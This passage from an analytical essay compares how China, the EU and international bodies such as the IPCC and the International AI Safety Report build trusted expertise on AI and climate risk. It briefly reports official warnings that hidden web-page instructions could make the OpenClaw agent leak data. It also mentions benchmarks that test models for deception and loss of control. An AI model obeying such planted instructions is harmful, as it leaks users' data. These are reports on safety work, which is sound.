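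Legal power alone doesn't enable the Office to tell whether an answer is true. The Future Society and other groups wrote to EU leaders in November that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them. The Office has made a start with the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which reports on a workshop about the skills and independence that outside testers need. Forty people could not check every claim themselves, so much depends on who those testers are and who pays them.

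The complaint about distance is harder to answer with staff or deadlines. Citizens can read a panel member's CV, but the rules don't entitle them to watch a meeting, and the forum reaches organisations more easily than ordinary people. Elected politicians provide some connection through a European Parliament working group, which has followed the Act since October 2024 and reports to the Parliament's committees in sessions that anyone can watch. National bodies such as Germany's new institute could also explain findings in their own languages and to publics they know, though their explanations of the same finding might differ.

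## China: state-recognised experts and a network of institutions

Jasanoff developed the concept of civic epistemology by studying democracies, where people who doubt an expert can publish, sue, protest or vote. China's government restricts all of these. When nobody objects to an official finding, an outsider can't easily tell whether people accept it or have no safe way to reject it. China has no direct equivalent of Britain's AI Security Institute. Instead, a network of universities and research centres represents the country abroad, a standards committee writes guidance at home, and state laboratories test models.

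### Does the idea work outside a democracy?

There is good evidence that Chinese people contest expert claims. Hepeng Jia's *Science in Movements* (2022) compares disputes in China over genetically modified food, dams and nuclear power. Jia notes that most research on scientific controversies comes from Western democracies. The three disputes took place under one political system but went very differently. The public rejected GM food on a large scale for years, environmental groups organised against dams, and nuclear power mostly caused quiet arguments within the elite. Jia attributes the differences to the media, the activists' strategies, the political openings they found, and how firmly the authorities controlled the relevant knowledge.

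GM food is the most revealing case because the government firmly supported it. Jin, who studied the debate on the social network Weibo, says research funding for GM organisms grew 22% a year from 2005, reaching about $2.5 billion in 2010. Few organised groups campaigned against the technology, and few established scientists took the public's side. In the summary of a chapter on the dispute, Jia writes that scientists still lost control of the subject because people worried about food safety and distrusted vested interests, and because new media amplified individual activists. One of the best known was Cui Yongyuan, a former state television host.

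Scientists appealed to the leadership for help. ChinaFile's *Paranoia and Public Opinion* mentions a 2013 petition from 61 people with government links. The agriculture ministry had certified two strains of GM rice as safe in 2009 but didn't let farmers grow them commercially in the following years. The official finding of safety did not end the dispute. Opinion later shifted, and Jin found a growing number of public posts in favour of the technology.

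A dispute over a chemical plant in Xiamen went better for the objectors. In 2007 Zhao Yufen, a chemist and member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, joined 104 other members of a national political advisory body in proposing that the plant move elsewhere. Thousands of residents then marched against it. The city suspended the project and consulted the public, and the plant went to a neighbouring city. An eminent scientist shared the marchers' objection, which probably made it safer to voice.

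Civic epistemology therefore applies to China, but in a weaker form. Researchers can study institutional practices there as they would elsewhere, but the public's expectations are much harder to establish. Open rejection of an expert claim is informative because it carries risks, but silence is weak evidence of what people think. Jia's comparison also suggests that it would be a mistake to look for one Chinese style, since the political room for each dispute seems to have mattered at least as much as any shared idea of good evidence.

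### The official ideal

Chinese leaders have promoted "scientific" and "democratic" decision-making since the 1980s, where "democratic" means consulting people before officials decide. National rules in force since September 2019 set out five steps for major decisions by local governments: public participation, expert assessment, risk assessment, legal review and collective discussion by the leadership. The rules require experts to work independently and sign their written opinions.

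Formally, this is close to the linear model, because experts advise and officials decide. But the Communist Party presents its programme as scientific, and Jia notes that science has traditionally been paramount in the state's ideology. Someone who disputes the science behind a policy can therefore appear to be challenging the Party.

The experts with the most authority have titles that the state recognises. The highest is academician, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences or the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), a university news item about a meeting of AI scientists in London, introduces the computer scientist Zhang Yaqin as a foreign academician before it gives his university posts. A position at an elite university also adds authority. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest,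 2025) explains that academics often carry policy ideas to the leadership and advise senior Party figures. University presidents are generally Party officials themselves, which keeps research priorities in line with national goals.

Most of this advice is private, but some is public. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, reports that two groups of legal scholars have added extreme risks to their proposals for a general AI law. A third group, at Nanjing University, has written its own model law, according to the newsletter's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. An earlier issue noted that the government has so far preferred to put AI provisions into existing laws. Scholars can thus propose a law in public with no assurance that officials will take it up. ChinaFile's commentary on GM food cautions that Chinese decision-making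 is fragmented and much less technocratic than people often assume.

### A network that represents China abroad

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, lists eight founding members of the association.

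| Type | Founding members |
| --- | --- |
| Universities | Tsinghua University; Peking University |
| Research institutes | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence; Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory; Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute; Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Centres under the industry ministry | CCID, the China Center for Information Industry Development; CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology |

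Unlike the other institutions on the list, CCID has done little work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or represent industrial development in a group otherwise concerned with safety. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* notes that the list omits a Beijing institute for AI safety and a similarly named Shanghai group, both launched in 2024.

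Several groups had been trying to become China's official institute, and a network let the government avoid choosing among them. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls the design political pragmatism. In October 2024, IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* had already identified several government-linked bodies doing work similar to that of the British and American institutes.

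CnAISDA's leading figures were prominent long before it existed. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in his field, and Xi Jinping has praised his work in a public letter. Yao told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, announced the network in Paris and said it had government support, but Singer and colleagues couldn't establish which part of the government supported it. CnAISDA relies on people with standing in universities and the state, whereas the British institute recruited many of its senior people from AI companies.

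As of June 2025, CnAISDA seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and it did not test models. Its main job was to talk to foreign counterparts, which gave China a way into discussions outside the United Nations, the forum China prefers. It was still doing this in July 2026, when it brought more than 70 people to a closed meeting in Shanghai, including conference delegates from Britain and the United States. Yao told them that trust in AI safety depends on open methods, shared standards and evaluations that others can reproduce. In their account of the meeting, the organisers say CnAISDA will continue to advance research on evaluation, but they don't mention any tests by the network itself.

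CnAISDA therefore most needs to convince foreign officials and scientists. In 2025 its website existed only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name, literally "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", reverses the order. The English version of a document from its launch proposes "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe, while the Chinese version proposes only early warnings about them. This difference may be due to loose translation, but a threshold is a firmer commitment because someone has to define it in advance.

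### How guidance becomes a rule

TC260, the technical committee on cybersecurity standards, has much more influence inside China. It works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, and has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework each September since 2024. The framework classifies AI risks and pairs them with countermeasures. According to China Daily (2024), TC260 presented the first version as a way to promote cooperation on AI security across society.

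The third version came out on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official announcement, says TC260 organised the drafting under the CAC's guidance. It names two participants, a cyberspace research academy and the CAC's technical support centre, and mentions other institutes and companies without naming them.

The framework isn't binding, but it can lead to rules quickly. Sheehan and Singer (2025) trace this process in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. Four months after the first version, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, took effect within the next nine months. The second version introduced a scheme for grading AI risks by how capable a system is, what it does and how widely people use it. Ten days later TC260 invited organisations to help turn the scheme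 into a formal standard.

The drafters come from a fairly narrow part of society. TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a draft guide to using AI safely, circulated for comment in January, names 22 of the organisations that wrote it and about 50 individual drafters. The organisations include ministry data centres, two state-owned banks, security testing centres, Huawei and Alibaba's cloud company. This resembles a German committee, except that the named organisations include no union or consumer group. The public can comment on a draft, and the framework's second version added complaint channels, as Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes, but neither gives ordinary people a part in writing the text.

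In March 2026 TC260 set up a separate working group for AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. One of its vice-chairs works at a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and another at CAICT. Zhou's laboratory is a member of CnAISDA, so the institutions that represent China abroad are largely the same as those that write its standards at home.

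For politically sensitive content, China already has a defined level of acceptable failure, which British MPs complained their country lacks. TC260's 2024 requirements for generative AI services list 31 risks in five categories, the first of which is content that violates "core socialist values". Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it shouldn't answer, and answer at least 95% of another set that includes questions about China's political system, so a developer can't pass by making the model avoid politics. Companies use these tests when they register public chatbots with the CAC.

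China has no comparable pass mark for whether AI systems could help make a weapon or escape human control, but official attention to these dangers has grown. AI Safety in China reported in 2025 that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that the 2026 framework includes a warning that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend".

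### Who tests the models

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, runs one of the main state-backed testing programmes. In February 2026 it expanded its AI Safety Benchmark to cover deception, loss of control, misuse in dangerous fields and the safety of AI agents. The first results of the year covered only agents that run on phones and other devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse malicious tasks. CAICT has usually published its results without naming the models, so readers can learn about problems in the industry but cannot tell which products have them. It had announced tests for only some of the new risks in the first half of 2026.

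A second centre linked to the same ministry began work on another benchmark in July. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the centre was recruiting companies and experts to help build it. The benchmark will cover content safety, "value alignment", robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will also test for 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in TC260's requirements. The centre justified the project by saying existing frameworks did not meet the need for a standardised test. Two ministry bodies are building separate tests, which is a drawback of not choosing a single institute.

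Companies themselves publish very few safety test results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), relaying a Reuters story, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers. Only 31 had a published safety result that readers could match to a specific model, and only nine had one by the day of release. The firms may have tested more models privately. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance under the ministry's guidance, but outsiders can't tell from these commitments how a particular model performed.

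American evaluations of Chinese models fill some of the gap, and so does Concordia AI, which tests leading models and publishes its findings. A May 2026 report listed in its index, *AI Safety in China*, found better safeguards against misuse but no progress on preventing loss of control. In August, Concordia AI reported that its risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. An organisation in Beijing can evidently publish unwelcome technical findings about advanced AI.

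Officials do speak plainly to the public when they think a product is dangerous. In early 2026 several agencies warned about OpenClaw, a popular program that lets an AI agent operate a person's computer. The national cybersecurity emergency team explained how hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent leak data. The Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the program's mascot. People forwarded one state newspaper report on the warnings more than 100,000 times. The agencies explained the danger in terms people could understand and gave practical advice, much as a British official might, but the advice carried the authority of an office rather than that of a known individual.

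### Who has the last word

In China, the regulator usually settles disputes. Large companies take part when TC260 drafts a standard, and they can object to a test at that stage. Once a company applies to register a chatbot, the CAC decides. Courts play a much smaller role than in America. Disputes between experts can go to higher officials, as the GM petition did, and the public may never learn the outcome.

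The public sees much more of the finished documents than of the arguments behind them. TC260 publishes its frameworks, invites comments on drafts and often names the drafters. Unlike a German inquiry commission, it does not attach dissenting opinions, so readers can't tell whether Huawei and a security ministry's institute disagreed about a risk, or which of them gave way. Germany's committees also work in private, but German voters can vote against the parties that sat on them.

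### Independent of whom?

Chinese supporters of this system regard coordination as a strength. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, argues in its foreword that AI spreads into new uses so quickly, and is so hard to test, that older management methods no longer fit and the industry urgently needs a common framework for action. Most of the few people who understand AI models work for the companies and laboratories that TC260 brings together. A standard those companies helped write is also more likely to be workable.

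The people behind CnAISDA can also argue that their closeness to power gives them influence. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, held a study session on AI whose official summary referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor them. Singer and colleagues think the network's experts may be influencing the leadership, though they also suspect the government supports CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in international discussions.

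Critics doubt that experts in this position can say what they think. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's political goals severely constrain companies and scientists, and that parts of the state's idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research showing that technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on why AI treaties might fail, adds that China's political system does not really aspire to have independent regulators.

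The critics are right about political content, where the test measures obedience to the Party. A foreign reader can't infer from a "safe" result of this kind whether a chatbot would help someone make a poison. But their objection doesn't automatically discredit a test of hacking or chemistry, because another laboratory could check the result if it had the method and the model. Many leading Chinese models can be downloaded, so outsiders can often run such checks without permission.

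The British institute sits in a government department and the EU's AI Office sits in the Commission, so being part of the state can't be the whole problem with the Chinese bodies. The larger difference is that MPs, journalists and rival experts can criticise the British and EU bodies in public. Chinese bodies are also close to the industry they assess. Companies help to write the standards, and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory both tests models and builds its own. If CAICT acted on Yao's call for reproducible evaluations by publishing its methods and the names of the models that failed, it would answer part of this criticism.

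## How three countries and India received the climate panel's reports

Governments worldwide have received the same reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) since 1990. The panel is the best documented case of one assessment format reaching publics with different ideas about whom to believe. Jasanoff compared its reception in the United States, Britain and Germany, and the geographer Martin Mahony has studied its troubles in India.

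### How the panel makes a report

The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Its thousands of volunteer scientists produce a set of reports about every six years, as Pearce and Mahony explain in *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2023). One working group covers the physical science, a second covers impacts and adaptation, and a third covers mitigation, meaning ways to limit warming. The panel's rulebook, IPCC (2013), sets out the procedure for producing each group's report.

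1. **Outline.** Experts draft an outline, and governments agree on its scope, schedule and budget.
2. **Authors.** Governments and observer organisations nominate experts. The scientists who run each working group choose from these lists and can add others. An author team should normally include at least two people from developing countries.
3. **Review.** Experts comment on the first draft, usually for eight weeks. Governments and experts then comment on a second. The panel later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.
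4. **Approval.** Government delegates go through a short summary for policymakers line by line, with authors in the room.
5. **Acceptance.** Governments accept the full report as a whole, without discussing each line.

The summary has to be "policy-relevant but policy-neutral". Authors can describe what different levels of emissions would do, but they can't tell governments which level to choose. Jasanoff sees the influence of the American Red Book, and so of the linear model, in this requirement. The approval step fits it badly, because diplomats would have little to negotiate if facts and politics were separate. The IPCC (2024) defends the step in a fact sheet, arguing that it makes the summary clearer and that the authors' presence keeps the summary consistent with the science.

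### United States: a dispute that scientists couldn't end

The IPCC has its reports peer reviewed and publishes the comments, as Americans often ask of experts. Yet doubts about human-caused warming persisted in Congress, the White House and much of the public. Jasanoff argues that this was because the IPCC's review lacked the open contest between rival experts that Americans expect. Reviewers send comments to authors, who decide what to do with them. Opponents of the panel's conclusions never got the equivalent of a cross-examination, so they had little reason to regard the matter as closed.

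In the United States, closure had to come from the courts. Massachusetts and other states sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for declining to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that these gases counted as air pollutants under the Clean Air Act and that the agency had to justify its inaction. Jasanoff reads the ruling as declaring it irrational to go against the international consensus without an explanation. The judges ruled on the agency's duty to the public in light of the climate scientists' findings, not on whether those findings were correct.

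In 2009 the EPA formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health. An appendix to its replies to critics (EPA, 2016) reproduces the IPCC's rules for preparing and reviewing reports, evidently because the agency expected Americans to ask whether the procedure was sound.

The dispute continued even after this. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC, and in February the EPA revoked its finding. Environmental groups went back to court.

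### Britain: were the scientists honest?

British politicians and voters never split over climate science as Americans did, and the disputes that arose ended quietly. When the government sent Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* to schools, a lorry driver sued to stop it. The judge heard evidence about particular statements, found nine errors and let schools show the film with guidance notes identifying the errors. In 2007 Channel 4 broadcast a sceptical documentary, *The Great Global Warming Swindle*. The broadcasting regulator concluded that viewers knew the mainstream theory well enough to judge the programme for themselves.

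The e-mail affair was much more serious. In November 2009, weeks before a UN climate summit in Copenhagen, someone released about 1,000 hacked e-mails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. In them, scientists disparaged their critics and refused to share data with known opponents. Some readers also thought the scientists had doctored data to exaggerate the warming.

The House of Commons science committee held an inquiry into whether the researchers had behaved properly, and deliberately did not examine the science. It questioned the unit's director, Phil Jones, harshly, but decided that the focus on him "has largely been misplaced" and blamed the institution's sloppy practices instead. The university commissioned two more inquiries, one led by a former senior civil servant and the other by a geologist in the House of Lords.

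This closely fits Jasanoff's account of Britain. An American sceptic would have had little use for a verdict on the researchers' conduct, because an honest scientist can still produce a temperature record that fails when critics reanalyse it.

Her account of Britain is less convincing on Nicholas Stern's review of the economics of climate change. She suggests that British distrust of models may explain why the country accepted the review's worst-case scenarios, which leading American economists called speculative. But those scenarios came from models too, so distrust of models seems a better reason to reject them than to accept them.

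### Germany: agreement before the panel reported

In August 1986, a few months after the Chernobyl nuclear accident, the cover of the magazine *Der Spiegel* showed Cologne Cathedral half under water, with the headline "climate catastrophe". The following year the Bundestag appointed politicians and scientists to an inquiry commission on protecting the atmosphere, as it later did for AI. In its third report, in 1990, the commission accepted that human activity was warming the planet and recommended cutting carbon dioxide emissions to 30% below 1987 levels by 2005. The cabinet reduced the target to 25%, but hardly anyone disputed the science.

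Jasanoff credits the commission with keeping opponents of regulation from upsetting the scientific consensus. But in a review of climate assessments, the US National Research Council criticised the commission's design because choosing experts through parliament rather than through scientific bodies might damage their credibility. After the e-mail affair, the German climate scientist Hans von Storch proposed an independent review of the IPCC that might even include sceptics, another sign of the German preference for including every side.

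However, Germany is a weak test of the IPCC itself, because the panel's first report also came out in 1990 and Germans had largely made up their minds without it. The commission may also deserve less credit than Jasanoff gives it, since by her account the public already feared catastrophe and had barely debated the evidence. Agreement on the science didn't settle policy. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government delayed the closure of nuclear power stations, hoping that concern about the climate would win people over, and met nationwide protests. The consensus on the science has since weakened. The AfD, which has sat in the Bundestag since 2017, disputes that people are the main cause of global warming.

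### India: who may describe the Himalayas?

The IPCC's 2007 assessment warned that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. *The Independent* traced the date to a 1999 story in the Indian magazine *Down to Earth*, which quoted the Indian scientist Syed Iqbal Hasnain. The claim reached the IPCC through sources that had not been peer reviewed, and the IPCC's authors added mistakes of their own. The glaciers are melting, but far too slowly to vanish by 2035.

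India's environment ministry had already released a study in late 2009 by the glaciologist V. K. Raina, who found that the glaciers had not retreated abnormally. The IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed this as "voodoo science", according to Carbon Brief, a climate news site. When the error came out two months later, the environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, said the 2035 date "was not based on an iota of scientific evidence", as Rediff reported. In February 2010 he spoke more calmly in parliament and attributed the date to "poorly substantiated estimates" (Lok Sabha, 2010).

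Ramesh said he respected the IPCC but that a country of India's size couldn't depend on it alone. His ministry's new Indian Network for Climate Change Assessment, which he called a sort of Indian IPCC, would link about 125 research institutions. Its first assessment, planned for November 2010, would cover the Himalayas, the coast, the Western Ghats and the north-east. The error strengthened the case for the network but didn't prompt it, since the ministry had launched it in October 2009, before the error became news.

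In *The predictive state*, Mahony (2014) places the episode in a longer history of Indian arguments over climate science. He argues that states have long used scientific calculation to know and govern their territory, and that global climate science seems to challenge this practice. The network gave the Indian state its own source of knowledge about the country's future climate.

In 1991, the Indian environmentalists Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain attacked an American institute's ranking of countries by emissions for treating methane from poor farmers' rice fields like carbon dioxide from rich people's cars. Forsyth, Beck and Mahony use the dispute to show how describing emissions in terms of gases can hide questions of justice between rich and poor countries.

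Indian critics therefore asked who had the standing to describe India, and for whose benefit. Being Indian was not enough to give someone that standing, since Pachauri and Hasnain were both Indian. The critics seem to have cared that the IPCC did not answer to the Indian state. But this evidence comes mainly from ministers and officials, so it is a weaker guide to what the Indian public expects. The government was also under pressure to limit emissions, which gave it its own reasons to call a frightening forecast alarmist.

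### The reforms of 2010 and what they left out

After the glacier error, the IPCC invited the InterAcademy Council, a body formed by national science academies, to review its procedures. Hicks and Ward note that the review appeared at the end of August 2010 and that the panel made several improvements. In 2011, governments meeting in Kampala revised the rules on the quality and openness of reviews and the conduct of approval sessions (IPCC 2011). By 2012, member governments had also given the panel a conflict-of-interest policy. The current rulebook includes a protocol for handling errors and requires authors to justify any unpublished source they use.

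Jasanoff calls the review an "inward-looking response". She accepts that the IPCC needed better internal checks and more openness, but thinks these are not enough to persuade outsiders. She would rather the IPCC make translation for different publics part of producing its reports.

The reforms dealt with some real complaints. The rule on sources was a sensible response to the 2035 date, and the conflict-of-interest policy addressed British worries about conduct. But the reforms gave American opponents no new way to test the evidence, and they left India as dependent as before on a body it didn't control.

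### Was it just lobbying?

Many people explain American doubt more simply, by saying that industry paid for it. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced how a few scientists with ties to industry and conservative think tanks cast doubt on research into tobacco smoke, acid rain and global warming.

Jasanoff accepts that the lobby existed, but replies that multinational companies spread their messages everywhere, and that Western countries don't differ much in how their media cover scientific disputes or how well their citizens understand science. Something else must explain why so many powerful Americans were persuaded by the message.

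This reply has gaps. A company can send the same message everywhere and still spend most where it expects the best return, and American politicians rely on private donations far more than German or British ones do. The timing is also a problem for her, because a national style changes slowly, but Republican and Democratic voters gave similar answers about global warming in the late 1990s and then moved far apart. Party politics explains that split better. It also better explains Australia, which inherited many of its institutions from Britain but exports a great deal of coal and had a long partisan fight over climate policy.

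Lobbying alone doesn't fully explain the differences between countries either. British sceptics had a court case with a wealthy backer and a documentary on national television, but made little headway. Money also doesn't explain why the American dispute went through the Supreme Court while the British one centred on Phil Jones's character. Jasanoff concedes in a note that some long American controversies, such as those over tobacco and asbestos, did end, and that each needs its own explanation. Most plausibly, industry and party leaders supplied much of the doubt, and American institutions gave doubters unusually many places to press their case. Jasanoff's theory explains how and where countries argue better than it explains how much they doubt.

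### What government approval buys

The IPCC holds approval sessions to give governments a stake in its findings. Pachauri told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had approved the latest report and therefore had "full ownership of its contents". De Pryck, who observed the panel's plenary sessions from 2014 to 2022, explains in *Governmental Approval* how delegates come to take ownership of a report.

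Delegates sit in alphabetical order by country, and the authors sit on a podium. If a few delegations object to a sentence, they meet the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the room or in a corridor. If many object, they form a contact group with two chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. If delegates still can't agree on the sentence, it can be included with a note of the disagreement or removed. Discussion closes when the chair puts the text to the room and nobody asks to speak.

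The authors have some power. The philosopher John Broome recalled that delegates once nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice, but relented when the authors threatened to resign. In 2014, however, governments fought over a graph that grouped emissions by countries' income, because it could have affected the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement. Frustrated authors complained that the result was a summary *by* policymakers.

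De Pryck considers approval one of the main reasons policymakers accept the IPCC as legitimate, and the UN's biodiversity panel has copied the procedure. Campaigners also cite the approved summaries in court. But approval doesn't commit a government to much. In 2018 the first Trump administration approved the summary on 1.5°C of warming, then had a statement put in the minutes that this "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement" of all its findings. Approval is also slow, even when the science is familiar. In March 2023 delegates took a week to agree on a summary whose text came largely, and often word for word, from reports the panel had already finished, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023).

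### The deadlock of 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, governments have been unable to agree on when the panel's next three reports should come out. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three in 2028, in time for the "global stocktake", a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that ends that year. Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, reports that Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want more time. Keating (2026), in *Q&A*, notes that the deadlock has been called unprecedented for the panel.

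The sixth failure came in Addis Ababa in October 2026, where delegates narrowed seven options to four. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, lists the remaining four.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
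| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Every option schedules the physical science report for the spring of 2028. The dispute is about the timing of the two reports that bear most directly on what countries should do. The options differ by at most ten months, and none would deliver those two reports before the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028.

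Both camps appeal to fairness. India told the meeting that its concern was the "meaningful participation" of scientists from developing countries, and Saudi Arabia objected to a plan "driven by the political priorities of a select group". The year before, Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) had found that supporters of the faster schedule also invoked inclusion. In Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), a climate envoy from a Pacific island state called the delay a "travesty". Countries with few officials need time to review thousands of pages, but many of the poorest countries, which have the fewest officials, want the faster schedule. Oil exporters also benefit if the mitigation report comes too late for the stocktake, so Saudi Arabia may be arguing about participation because it suits its interests, even if India is sincere.

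The Addis Ababa meeting also failed to agree on a budget, which left the panel close to losing its authority to spend money. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) links the growing difficulty of approval to the politicisation of climate change. It also contrasts the IPCC's six-to-seven-year cycle with the annual reports that the UN's new AI panel must write.

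On 4 December, after three days of online talks, governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off a decision on the report schedule until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, praised the "constructive tone". Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the panel's press release "misleading" because the work would continue only under very difficult conditions. Skea had warned in April that all three reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the schedule before the end of 2026. If he was right, the delay gives the countries that wanted more time what they sought, even though governments have not agreed to a later schedule.

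## The International AI Safety Report and tests shared between institutes

Britain commissioned an international report on AI risks after the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A UK government press release names the IPCC, the international climate panel, as one inspiration for the report's principles. But Britain left out line-by-line approval, which gives the climate panel much of its official backing but also causes many of its delays. The summits also led to a network of government institutes that test AI models together. Both the report and the tests are meant to give countries a common set of facts about AI, even if they then act on those facts differently.

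### A chair with the last word

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which sets the rules for the first edition, lets him choose the writers, set the scope and decide the final wording. Each government that attended the Bletchley summit nominates one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, as do the UN, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The panel meets at least twice and comments on drafts. If its members can't agree, Bengio decides, and those who still object can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. These notes resemble the special votes, or written dissents, in a German inquiry commission, except that panel members don't vote on the text.

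Under the same rules, the writers must state where experts agree, explain where and why they disagree, and recommend no policies. They can cite research that hasn't been peer reviewed, because the field moves quickly. The IPCC's glacier error shows the danger of this, though an AI report limited to reviewed papers would be badly out of date.

More than 30 people wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Outside specialists read early drafts, then senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and the advisory panel reviewed a full draft. The writers used these comments "where appropriate", so no reviewer had a veto. To show uncertainty, they used scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. The writers consider it plausible, for example, that AI progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically. That range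 may be honest, but it gives ministers little help in deciding what to prepare for.

The report comes out quickly because one person can settle disagreements. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published an update on AI capabilities in October 2025. Bengio and colleagues published another on safeguards in November, and the second edition followed in February 2026.

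The drawback of this speed is that governments aren't committed to the findings the way they are to the IPCC's. The 2026 AI report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. According to the UK government's July 2025 membership list, *International AI Safety Report*, panel members agree only to share and promote the findings in their own countries.

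Britain still has a large role. It owns the report's copyright, and its AI Security Institute runs the secretariat together with Mila, an AI institute in Quebec where Bengio has an affiliation. The UK government (2025) promised to provide a secretariat until countries agree on a long-term international home. The arrangement also looks British in Jasanoff's sense, because it relies on one respected person's judgement, with officials in support. People who expect an open contest between experts, or a committee that represents every side, have less reason to defer to Bengio.

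### Which governments took part

The panel for the January 2025 edition had representatives from 30 countries, including the United States, China and Britain, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). The panel for the 2026 edition had representatives from 29 countries, not including the United States. *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, on the blog equitablefutures, reports that the United States declined to back the 2026 edition and that Bengio confirmed this.

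American experts stayed involved in the report despite the withdrawal. The 2026 writers include researchers at Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed drafts. The withdrawal therefore reduced the report's political support more than its expertise.

China's government nominated a panel member for 2026. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin were senior advisers, and the writing group included Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI. But none of China's leading AI developers are on the list of industry reviewers, so the companies with the most direct knowledge of Chinese models had no formal part in the review.

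The list from July 2025, which still included an American, shows whom governments trusted to represent them.

| Nominated by | Position of the nominee |
| --- | --- |
| United States | Deputy general counsel for AI and technology, Commerce Department |
| United Kingdom | Chief scientific adviser, Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Germany | Head of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) |
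| European Union | Adviser in the AI Office |
| China | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation |
| India | Professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras |

The British nominee, a scientist in public service, and the German nominee, the head of a recognised institution, both fit Jasanoff's scheme. The scheme would predict a leading technical expert from the United States, which instead nominated a lawyer. But each country made only one nomination, and the choice may have depended on who was available.

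It is harder to find out how people received the report. Yao called the interim version "timely and authoritative" in a UK government press release, but he was later one of the report's advisers, and the British government chose the quotation. One of the report's routes into German policy is KIRA, the think tank that lobbied for a national AI institute and supplied a core writer and a special adviser to Bengio. These examples suggest that specialists take the report seriously, but they provide almost no evidence of what the wider public thinks.

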